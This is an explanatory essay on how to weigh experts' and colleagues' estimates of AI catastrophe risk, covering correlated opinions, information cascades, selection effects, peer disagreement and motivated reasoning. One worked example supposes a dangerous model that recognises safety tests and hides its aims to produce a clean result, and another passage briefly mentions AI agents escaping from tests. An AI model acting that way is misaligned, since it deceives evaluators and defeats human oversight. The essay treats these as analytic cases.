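A person whose colleagues all put the risk of an AI catastrophe near 20% has some reason to put it there too. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study evidently thought so, since the best crux for each side was a change of mind among people like themselves. Agreement among informed people is evidence, and its likelihood ratio depends heavily on how they came to agree.

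Suppose two researchers and a listener all start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each researcher then studies a different body of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and arrives at 25%. If the listener knows that they worked separately, both ratios apply, and the listener's odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%, which is higher than either researcher's estimate. If the researchers had read the same papers, the second opinion would add nothing, and the listener should stop at 25%. The same reasoning applies to reassuring evidence, so two people who each fell from 10% to 3.6% on separate evidence would together justify 1.2%.

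Most colleagues fall somewhere between these cases. They have some knowledge of their own, but they also read the same reports and talk to each other, so a mistake in one well-known report can affect all their estimates. Their opinions are therefore correlated and carry less information than the same number of independent opinions would.

### The effective number of opinions

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For *n* equally accurate people, the effective number is:

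*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two people, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* outlines where the formula comes from. If one estimate has an error variance (average squared error) of *V*, the average of *k* independent estimates has a variance of *V*/*k*, and the average of *n* correlated estimates has a variance of *V*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting these two variances equal and solving for *k* gives the formula.

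For ten people with a correlation of 0.8, the result is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If ten colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.8, ninety more such colleagues add almost no information, while one equally well-informed outsider with unrelated errors adds a full independent opinion. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, likewise describe the contribution of one more correlated expert as usually very small. If the ten colleagues say 20% and the outsider says 2%, weighting all eleven people equally gives an average of 18%. Giving the colleagues a combined weight of 1.22 and the outsider a weight of 1 gives 12%.

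Choosing *r* is the hard part. It measures how correlated people's errors are, so it can be low even when their estimates are nearly identical, as with ten accurate thermometers in one room. Nobody can measure the errors in forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but a group can check its past forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. If its members usually missed in the same direction, *r* is probably high.

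Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert judgments about quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed. He also found that dependence between their central estimates was associated with worse statistical accuracy but smaller percentage errors. Correlation is therefore a reason to give less weight to the number of people who agree, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

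### How a consensus can form from two opinions

People can study a question separately and still reach a consensus that leaves out most of what they learned. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* with a model in which people decide one after another and see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. To apply it to AI risk, suppose several people privately investigate whether the case for an AI catastrophe is sound. Each starts at even odds and forms an impression that has a 60% chance of being right. They then announce their verdicts in turn.

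1. Ann has a favorable impression of the case, so she says yes.
2. Bob can tell what Ann's impression was. If his is also favorable, he says yes. If it is unfavorable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says yes.
3. Carol knows that Ann's impression was favorable and that Bob's probably was, which makes the odds 12 to 7 that the case is sound. An unfavorable impression of her own would lower them only to 8 to 7. She says yes whatever her impression is.
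4. Dan hears three people say yes, but he knows that Carol would have said it anyway. He is in the same position as she was, so he says yes too, and so does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade. The hundredth person hears 99 people say yes but learns about the impressions of only two, one of whom may have tossed a coin. Everyone has reasoned correctly, yet such a group has a 37% chance of settling on the wrong answer, only slightly lower than the 40% chance that Ann is wrong on her own. If people had announced their impressions instead of their answers, the later people would almost certainly have reached the right answer.

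The outcome also depends on who speaks first. If the two earliest speakers had said no, the same people with the same impressions could have settled on no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment that ran several separate music markets in which people could see which songs others had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market had little to do with its popularity in another. A respected first speaker makes the problem worse. If the others believe Ann is even slightly better informed than they are, Bob will follow her against his own impression, and everyone after him will repeat Ann's opinion.

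Cascades are fragile. In the example, a public report as informative as one person's impression could lower the odds from 12:7 to 8:7. The next person with an unfavorable impression would then say no, and others would again learn something from the verdict. A consensus that rested only on a cascade should break easily. Both sides in the institute's study kept their views through eight weeks of opposing argument, so cascades alone explain those views poorly. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, conformity is much more robust where dissenters face sanctions, but sanctions give people a motive to conform without giving them evidence that the group is right.

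Stating beliefs as percentages helps to prevent cascades. Someone with an unfavorable impression might say 12% when they would otherwise have said 15%, and a listener can infer the impression from the difference. The listener couldn't do this if the person only said "I'm worried." Percentages help less if everyone rounds to the same few familiar numbers.

### Who hears the arguments and who stays

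In a skeptical 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gave selection effects as one reason for his unease about very high estimates of existential risk from AI, although he still considered the risk important. Selection can happen at several points. People often hear the arguments through forums and friend groups that already attract those who enjoy speculative reasoning. Those who find the arguments convincing have a reason to stay, while the others tend to move on to other work. People who are unconvinced rarely spend even a month writing down their reasons, whereas those who are convinced may spend years developing the case.

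An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument that convinces 10% of them if it is weak and 50% if it is strong. Suppose also that 60% of the people it convinces join the field, along with 2% of the rest.

| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced people in the field | 60 | 300 |
| Unconvinced people in the field | 18 | 10 |
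| Share of the field that is convinced | 77% | 97% |
| Convinced people outside | 40 | 200 |
| Unconvinced people outside | 882 | 490 |
| Share of outsiders who are unconvinced | 96% | 71% |

A newcomer who meets a convinced member of the field learns little about whether the argument is strong, because most members would be convinced even if it were weak. The likelihood ratio in favor of a strong argument is 97% ÷ 77%, or about 1.3. If the newcomer had instead picked someone at random from the 1,000 and found them convinced, the ratio would have been 50% ÷ 10%, or 5.

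One reply is that people also join because the arguments are good. In the example, 310 people join the field if the argument is strong and 78 if it is weak. The number who join is therefore better evidence of an argument's strength than how much they agree, provided we know how many people heard it and what else, such as available jobs, attracted them.

Skeptics outside the field are selected too, so meeting an unconvinced outsider also gives the newcomer only weak evidence. The ratio is 71 ÷ 96, or about 0.74, because most people left outside the field are unconvinced even when the argument convinces half of those who hear it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem with a vote on a risky project among those able to carry it out. The vote could leave out people who judged the project a bad idea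 early on and so never acquired the ability. Likewise, surveys of people who build advanced AI may miss those who think it too dangerous to build, and surveys of safety researchers may miss those who think the danger is slight.

Professional habits also favor skepticism. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk** suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't really consider extinction a possible outcome, because the arguments for it are harder to make to people with more conservative standards of evidence. Such a researcher may still give a percentage in a survey, but that is little evidence of a stable opinion. High standards of evidence are often a strength, but they are less useful for telling an unlikely event from an unprecedented one.

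Written objections to the case for AI risk are easier to find than they used to be. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse several philosophically in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of the authors work at universities, but Uuk is also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. People who examine the other side's arguments may do so fairly and still miss objections that a committed opponent would have found.

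Selection is hardest to notice when it looks like a standard of quality. Someone might decide to listen only to people who have shown they can think seriously about strange futures, and then observe that none of them puts the risk below 10%. If being worried was part of what made those people seem serious, their agreement is very weak evidence about the risk. A skeptic who listens only to people who avoid speculation has the same problem.

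### Does knowledge cause concern?

One defense of the concerned group is that its members know more about the subject. The main evidence is that, in Field's survey, concern was linked to familiarity with AI safety terms. Of the respondents who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

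These figures alone don't show whether knowledge raises concern or concern leads people to learn the terms. People who know a field's terms are often more likely to believe its claims, whether or not the claims are true. For example, people who know the terms of epidemiology probably worry more about pandemics, and people who know the terms of astrology are probably more likely to believe in horoscopes.

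The relationship was also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one accounted for about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten safety researchers, most of whom Field found through the fellowship that supported the survey, may account for part of this correlation. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3. About 10% of the people invited responded, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

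The survey included a small experiment on whether knowledge raises concern. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts. Three, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts against a large, immediate effect of knowledge but can't rule out a slower one, since the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

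The longer studies already described had different results. Newcomers at the Harvard event became more concerned after an hour, though the event had no comparison group, while skeptics in the institute's study remained skeptical after a median of 80 hours. Knowledge may well raise concern among people who have never considered the subject, but it doesn't seem to explain why informed people disagree. A better test would be to offer places on a long course by lottery and compare those who got in with those who didn't. Until someone runs such a test, the correlation is little reason to defer to the people who know the terms.

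### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have asked how a person should respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally likely to be right, disagrees with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes the best-known example, by David Christensen. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both usually get such sums right, but this time one arrives at $43 each and the other at $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

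The most discussed form of the conciliatory view gives a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) argues that rejecting equal weight has the absurd result that a person could come to think they were the better judge merely by noticing each disagreement and assuming that the other had made most of the mistakes. Under Elga's rule, as Sherman quotes it, people who discover a disagreement should give themselves the same chance of being right that they would have given if they had imagined such a disagreement before thinking the question through and hearing the other person's answer.

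The equal weight view also requires that a reason for discounting a peer be independent of the disagreement. "She puts the risk at 1%, so she can't have understood the arguments" breaks this rule, and so does "he puts it at 20%, so he must be gullible". A long record of bad forecasts would be an acceptable reason.

People can split the difference between two estimates in several ways. For 20% and 1%, averaging the percentages gives 10.5%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.8%. The order of meetings can also matter. If a person at 20% moves halfway towards each peer they meet, meeting one at 1% and then one at 20% leaves them at about 15%. Meeting the same peers in the opposite order leaves them at 10.5%. Averaging all three estimates at once removes the effect of order and gives about 14%.

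On the steadfast view, a person may reasonably keep their belief after discovering such a disagreement. Peter van Inwagen's reason is that people may have insights they cannot fully communicate, but the other person may have them too. Thomas Kelly once argued that an opinion only stands in for the evidence behind it, so anyone who has studied that evidence and then adds the opinion counts the evidence twice. This warning is useful for people who have read Carlsmith's report and also defer to Carlsmith. But a capable person's judgment can still help others assess how strong the evidence is, as when a forensic expert tells a jury what a set of fingerprints shows.

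In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a credence of 30%, but two people misjudge it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%. Kelly doubts that this makes 80% reasonable. Some philosophers reply that a capable colleague's agreement is evidence even when it is misleading. Either way, a group whose members consult only each other can't discover an error they have all made.

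Philosophers still dispute the conciliatory view. Justin (2025) defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism* but acknowledges that it has been severely criticized and that someone has already written its "obituary". Some critics say it defeats itself, because equally capable philosophers reject it and it would require its supporters to give it up. *Reflection and disagreement* (2007) denies that equal weight means suspending judgment about everything one's well-informed friends dispute.

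It is rarely clear who counts as a peer on AI risk. Safety researchers know more about alignment, superforecasters have better general forecasting records, and the two groups did about equally well on the tournament's short-range questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating such unclear cases much like disagreements between peers. If so, the conciliatory view gives a person no reason to defer only to their own group. Someone who raises an estimate because colleagues are worried should also lower it because capable outsiders are not, unless there is an independent reason to trust the colleagues more. Staying steadfast is also harder to justify when many people disagree than when one does, though their number counts for less if they all learned from the same teachers.

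### Why Aumann's theorem does not settle the matter

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. As Bostrom and colleagues state it, rational people who update by Bayes' rule must have identical credences if they started with the same ones and if their current credences and their rationality are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these facts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end.

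People who disagree about AI risk don't meet these conditions. Many start from different assumptions about, for example, how often the world changes abruptly, and Bostrom and colleagues consider the condition of identical starting points especially doubtful. Published estimates often refer to different events, so people may not know each other's credence in any one claim. People are also only roughly rational, and neither side can be certain that the other has reasoned well.

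Continued disagreement after discussion therefore doesn't prove that someone is being dishonest or foolish. The theorem also doesn't imply that people should settle on a number between their earlier estimates, since people who pool separate evidence may end up above or below both, like the two researchers at 25%.

### Checks on a group's opinion

A person can first trace opinions to their sources by asking each colleague whose view carries weight what persuaded them and where they first heard the argument. Suppose five people put the risk at 20%. Two rely on Carlsmith's report, one on a talk about the report, and one on those three, while the fifth has studied how often AI agents escape from tests. The five estimates then have roughly two sources. The same check applies to five skeptics who all rely on one essay. Someone who has already read the report or the essay should give little further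 weight to people who only repeat it.

Groups can also collect estimates before discussing a question. Each member writes down a percentage and a main reason without seeing anyone else's, and the group keeps these first answers. If people have to speak in turn, the least senior should go first. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in inverse order of seniority, and some courts, including those of the U.S. Navy, still do something similar. A group that wants to learn more than its members already believe should ask a few informed outsiders the same question.

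A third check is to record a person's own estimate from the arguments separately from the estimate they reach after allowing for what other people think. If people announce only the second estimate, later listeners will count the same opinions again. Suppose the first of five people says 40% from their own reading of the arguments, while the other four would each say 10% from theirs. The four speak in turn, and each announces the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of what they have heard, which gives 25%, 21%, 19% and 18%. The five announced figures average 25%, but the five people's own estimates average 16%.

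A person can share their own estimate with colleagues and make decisions using a second estimate that takes other people's views into account. Bostrom and colleagues offer a similar slogan for group decisions, "comply in action, defy in thought." Someone can go along with the group's decision and still tell the group that their own estimate differs. A written record might read: "My own reading is 8%. My colleagues are near 20% but share most of their sources, and the two outsiders I asked said 1% and 3%. I act on 9%." If one of the outsiders later turns out to have relied on the other, the writer can see which number to change.

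## Checking whether identity, status or income is holding the belief in place

A written record can separate a person's own reading of the arguments from their colleagues' views, but it can't show why they found some arguments more convincing than others. Someone whose friends, reputation or salary depend on a belief has reasons to keep it that are unrelated to evidence. In psychology, motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Identity-protective cognition is the form in which the conclusion is welcome because it protects a person's standing in a group. People can easily use these ideas to dismiss those who worry about AI risk as a cult and those who don't as paid to ignore the risk. Several of the best-known findings behind these ideas are also weaker than their fame suggests.

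### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, is the best-known advocate of this theory. He argues that one citizen's opinion on a question such as gun control hardly affects policy, but a citizen who holds the wrong opinion can lose friends. People can therefore benefit from arriving at their group's answer, and those who reason well should be especially good at getting there. The rival explanation, the "science comprehension thesis", is that the public disagrees about such questions because many people lack knowledge and reasoning skills. If that is right, skilled people should disagree less.

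Kahan and his colleagues tested the two explanations in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave people the results of a study and asked what they showed. The problem was hard because the raw counts in such a study can be misleading. Suppose 150 of 200 patients who use a skin cream get better, and so do 45 of 50 who don't use it. More users than non-users recover, but the recovery rate is 75% for users and 90% for non-users, so the cream seems to do harm.

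People with high numeracy (skill with quantitative information) did much better than the rest when the numbers described a treatment for a skin rash. When the same numbers described a gun-control ban, answers became less accurate and divided along political lines. The most numerate people were more divided than the others, as Kahan's theory predicted. If the same were true of AI risk, the most capable people on each side would be the best at explaining away inconvenient evidence.

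Later studies have mostly failed to find the numeracy effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical critique of Kahan's account, lists four studies from 2020 to 2022 that did not find it. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro and colleagues took objections to those studies into account and still found no effect. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement or motivated reasoning across a wide range of contentious scientific issues. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs.

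These results count against the claim that cleverness makes bias worse, but they don't rule out a more general tendency to resist unwelcome conclusions. *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on how people come to treat scientific claims they consider morally wrong as empirically wrong. Both sides of the AI debate could make that mistake. A concerned person may find it callous to call the risk small, and an AI developer may find it insulting to hear that their work endangers everyone, but neither reaction is evidence about the risk.

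### The backfire effect

A more dramatic claim is that correcting people can make them believe an error more strongly. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles, some of which included a correction. One article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read a correction saying that investigators had found no stockpiles were more likely to believe Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who read no correction. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. When they repeated the Iraq test with different wording, the correction did not backfire among conservatives as a whole, although a correction about tax cuts did.

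Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired, even though many of the issues were politically divisive. The effect may still occur in special circumstances, but it is no reason to avoid giving people evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study gives no reason either, since none of the concerned participants raised their estimates after hearing from skeptics.

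The four researchers later collaborated on a study of fact-checks during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Corrections of Donald Trump's claims made even his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of him. This suggests a more realistic danger is that someone revising a credence will accept a correction without changing their conclusion. For example, the concerned person who went from 20% to 43% after the break-in at Hugging Face may later learn that such accidents are common and accept the skeptic's lower likelihood ratio. If they still stay at 43%, they have not applied the correction, which should lower their credence to 27%.

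### Cognitive dissonance after a commitment

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory, people try to reduce this discomfort, sometimes by changing a belief. Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* describes a classic result in which people who had worked hard to join a group had more trouble seeing how boring it was than people who had joined easily. People who complete a doctorate in machine learning or a long retraining for AI safety work have also worked hard to join a group.

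Public commitment should have a similar effect. In the usual experiment, called induced compliance, people write an essay against their own view. If they felt free to refuse, they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their view should shift towards the essay's. FORRT traces how researchers came to treat this freedom as necessary for the effect, which also helped to distinguish dissonance from rival explanations.

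The largest test of this prediction did not support it. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discuss an experiment that they and others ran in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. The researchers gave one group more choice than another about writing the essay, and found no significant difference between the groups' attitudes afterwards. But people who argued against their own view did move towards the position they argued for, compared with people who wrote on a neutral topic. The older evidence was also weak, because the earlier experiments that Sleegers and colleagues collected had a median of 13.5 people per group, when detecting a typical effect in social psychology would take about 86.

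Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, defend the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that even people in the "low choice" group felt moderately free, so it is no surprise that they changed their minds too. In two reanalyses of the data, they add, people who felt freer changed their attitudes more, although that correlation may have other causes. They also note that the 1983 article on which the replication was based found the effect in only one of its two studies, and that thousands of experiments have tested the theory in other ways. Sleegers and colleagues accept that their result does not refute the theory as a whole. But they reply that some earlier studies also had high levels of choice in the low-choice group, and that the researchers who ran them still counted the results as support.

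For a person with a public position on AI risk, the finding that held up may matter more than the one that failed. Someone paid to write warnings or reassurances about AI may gradually come to believe them more. This could happen without dissonance, because thinking up arguments for a view also exposes the writer to them. However, the experiment concerned students' views on tuition fees, and a considered estimate of AI risk may be harder to change.

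### The cult that was supposed to double down

The most famous evidence for dissonance came from a small group of UFO believers near Chicago. Their leader, Dorothy Martin, believed extraterrestrials had told her by telepathy that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Festinger and two other psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

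No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists' book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), believers who had shunned publicity began to seek it, and their faith survived. The story became the standard example of people who double down when events prove them wrong, and scholars even used it to explain the spread of early Christianity. Dawson (1999) wanted to shift the study of failed prophecy away from the details of Festinger's theory, but agreed that many groups survive such failures. *The Care and Feeding of False Beliefs* compares the group with Republicans who believed that their candidate had won the 2020 presidential election, but argues that dissonance cannot sustain a false belief without other support, such as repetition and a meaningful social group.

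In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers and concluded that its central claims are false. The group had tried to win converts well before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent out announcements and published two of them in a magazine, and the group was planning a book. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing".

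The psychologists also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. The book describes this period as one of little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin spent an hour and a half explaining the prophecy to an Air Force sergeant, and the book cites this to show how much energy the group was putting into recruiting.

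The researchers also had a great deal of influence. One observer invented psychic messages, and members called Festinger's co-author Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had special spiritual importance. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken came back and announced that his own doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message that saved the prophecy. The outburst of faith that Festinger took as confirmation of his theory was therefore partly a response to Riecken.

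The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and her followers later filled 24 volumes with her teachings without defending the prophecy. Festinger's accounts are inconsistent. The 1956 book lists only eight heavily committed people among 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, but a year later he described a group of 25 to 30 who "believed completely".

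Kelly may go too far in places. He treats Martin's remark as a retraction, but it could also have been a way to save face, which is the kind of behavior dissonance theory is meant to explain. He found no record that Charles Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. A blog post, *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks his arguments completely overturn the older work. The Harmon-Joneses add that Festinger named five conditions for beliefs to intensify and never claimed the effect would last forever.

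The group did keep its revised story going for some days, and Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. Studies of other groups show a similar pattern for recruitment but are less clear about belief. Kelly cites a Pentecostal group that did not seek converts after its own failed apocalypse, though its members still expected war when they came out of their shelters. He also argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study.

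The cult is therefore poor evidence about what people worried about AI will do if 2028 passes without a catastrophe. They may well drop a dated forecast and keep the outlook that produced it, as Martin did. That can be reasonable if the date was a small part of the outlook, but the failed forecast should still lower their confidence in it somewhat. The same applies to a skeptic who keeps the same low estimate of the risk after language models do a task the skeptic predicted they never would.

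### What the concerned may have at stake

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described three faulty thoughts that had made them too confident in AI risk. One was a wish for meaning. They were good at mathematics and computer science, which already offered money, enjoyment and respect. All they still wanted was "cosmic significance", which a career spent saving humanity would provide. The contributor called this fertile ground for motivated reasoning.

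The second was language. People easily imagine a "self-driving car" as a driver with intentions, whereas a "pre-driven car" sounds like a machine following rules that engineers wrote. The contributor said that no argument for AI risk had stayed convincing once it was reworded in terms like "pre-driven". This is a useful check on careless metaphors, but it can also remove the point in dispute, because avoiding words for goals doesn't settle whether future systems will pursue goals of their own.

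The third was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number or scale comes to mind first. People usually state probabilities as percentages, which makes a figure with thirty zeros after the decimal point feel absurd. The survey in which a median of 5% became 1 in 15 million supports the contributor's point that the scale matters. But avoiding one anchor doesn't guarantee a better estimate. The contributor then suggested, in what they called a very rough draft, that the probability of AI safety work being effective was below 10⁻⁵⁰, which is less likely than winning a one-in-ten-million lottery seven times in a row.

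Readers who replied mostly asked for the arguments against AI risk itself, which the contributor had offered to supply separately. Their request was reasonable, because although the contributor had good reason to distrust how the old belief was formed and to re-examine it, that alone was little reason to think the risk small.

A concerned person may stand to lose more than meaning. Some live with people who hold the same belief, and most of their friends hold it too. Many safety organizations depend on donors who give because they think the risk is large, so a researcher who lowers their estimate to 0.1% may struggle to justify the next grant.

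### What the unconcerned may have at stake

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio gives an unusually frank account of the pressures against taking AI risk seriously. He began his research career in 1986 and had long thought of AI as good for science and society. Around 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of AI. He recalls that he understood the arguments but hadn't digested what they meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

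Yoshua Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT, in late 2022, by looking for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. He had thought that AI as capable as people was decades to centuries away, but he now had 90% confidence that it was 5 to 20 years away. He signed a public letter calling for caution, partly because he worried that people could misuse such systems. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Bengio explains that changing his mind was hard because it meant questioning the value of his work and his view of himself as someone who does good. He compared it to learning that one has been building a bomb, in an interview for Time's *Yoshua Bengio*.

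Pride could explain why Bengio didn't see the danger sooner, but so could his beliefs about the technology. In 2019 he believed that powerful AI was far off and would probably work quite differently from existing systems. Those beliefs gave him less reason to worry and less reason to think that safety research could succeed yet. ChatGPT was strong evidence that powerful AI was not far off, and he changed his mind within months of seeing it. Both explanations may be partly right, and even Bengio would probably struggle to say how much of the delay each one caused.

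Bengio also had a motive to return to being less worried. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry. Elsewhere he mentions a young grandchild and days when he wishes he could brush the thoughts aside. So fear and hope aren't neatly split between worried people and skeptics. A worried person may long for good news, and a skeptic may enjoy being the calm one.

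Money can matter as well as pride. An engineer at an AI company may hold shares whose value depends on the company being free to build larger systems. If the engineer came to believe that those systems had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, staying would be hard to justify and leaving could be expensive. An academic without shares may still have students, grants and a reputation tied to the field's success.

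### Is high risk part of being a rationalist?

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a superforecaster said that belief in high AI risk seemed fairly central to the identity of the rationalist community, which they described as a relatively small group with a strong sense of superiority to outsiders. They added that groups like that are not known for examining their central beliefs dispassionately. The superforecaster thought rationalists knew more about AI risk than superforecasters did, and did not claim that rationalists were wrong. The superforecaster's own estimate of the risk had recently moved towards theirs but was still well below 50%.

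Another participant replied that rationalists value changing their minds, so they can be expected to do it more often and end up closer to the truth. That is plausible, but people can value open-mindedness and still be slow to revise the belief their friends care about most. The superforecaster also granted that optimists have biases, including a habit of expecting things to stay as they are, which works well for most forecasting questions but may fail for a truly new technology.

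A related argument broke out on LessWrong after some critics of the case for doom began calling themselves the Optimist community. One member objected that most people who have thought hard about advanced AI, including academics, forecasters and rationalists, don't see themselves as part of an optimist or pessimist camp. They added that inventing the camps could create divisions between friends. Another member found this evasive, arguing that the existing communities were pessimistic whether or not anyone used the word.

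The first member answered with examples of how widely opinion varied. One researcher gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without special effort, another put the total risk at 10–20%, and a third put it at about 33%. These examples are fair evidence that the community tolerates disagreement. But even the most optimistic estimate implies a risk of about 10% without special effort, roughly 26 times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. A better test would be whether someone who says 0.4% keeps the same friends and invitations as someone who says 20%.

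A third participant noticed that "optimist" can mean someone who thinks doom is unlikely or someone with a hopeful temperament. People generally admire hopefulness, so a low credence in doom can feel like a virtue, though a high one can too in a group that prizes facing hard truths.

### Moving apart for good reasons

Two people can also respond to the same evidence in opposite ways without any bias when they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed this mathematically in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014).

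Suppose Eva and Frank both think there is a 20% chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and then a company tests it. A harmless model has an 80% chance of a clean result, since even harmless models make mistakes. A dangerous model has a 30% chance if it can't recognize the test and a 95% chance if it can, because it then hides its aims. Eva thinks there is a 90% chance that the model can recognize tests, and Frank thinks there is a 10% chance.

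| | Eva | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result if the model is dangerous | 88.5% | 36.5% |
| Chance of a clean result if it is harmless | 80% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 1.1 | 0.46 |
| Credence after a clean result | 22% | 10% |
| Credence after a bad result | 13% | 44% |

After a clean result, Eva is slightly more worried than before and Frank is much less worried. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, though a bystander might accuse Eva of refusing to accept good news or Frank of being naive. Their disagreement is about whether models recognize tests, which researchers can investigate.

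The table can also be used to check Eva's honesty. If she reasons as described, visible misbehavior should reassure her a little, because a dangerous model that knows it is being watched would rarely misbehave. If a bad result also makes her more worried, her belief about tests can't explain her reaction to the clean one, since by conservation of expected evidence the two results can't both raise her credence. The corresponding check for Frank is whether he is prepared to raise his credence to 44% after a bad result.

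The philosopher Kevin Dorst makes a different argument in *Rational Polarization* (2023), about evidence that is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves people unsure how they ought to respond to it. One of his examples is a string of letters with blanks that may or may not form a word. Someone who finds a word knows that there is one, but someone who doesn't can't be sure whether no word fits or they failed to think of it. Because finding a word is clearer evidence than not finding one, people who look for a word will on average become more confident that there is one.

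A concerned person who scrutinizes skeptical essays will find real flaws in some of them, and a skeptic who scrutinizes warnings will do the same. This can make each of them more accurate about the arguments they examine, yet their beliefs will predictably move further apart. The usual form of conservation of expected evidence assumes that people always know what their evidence supports, and Dorst's proof drops that assumption. Someone who accepts the proof can still reduce the divergence by spending as long looking for flaws in arguments for their own view as in arguments against it.

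Bengio draws a comparison with machine learning, where models trained on the same data can all fit it well and still make very different predictions about cases the data don't cover. He thinks people should likewise keep considering several competing views, including ones they dislike, as long as they are consistent with facts and logic.

### What a motive can and cannot show

A belief can be true even if someone has a motive for holding it. A toxicologist paid to study a poison may have a financial reason to call it dangerous and still be right. But a motive can reduce how much others learn from what a person says. Suppose an employee has a 95% chance of calling the company's AI system safe if it is safe and a 70% chance if it is dangerous, and otherwise calls it dangerous. If the employee calls it safe, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is only about 1.4. If the employee calls it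 dangerous, the ratio in favor of danger is 30 ÷ 5, or 6.

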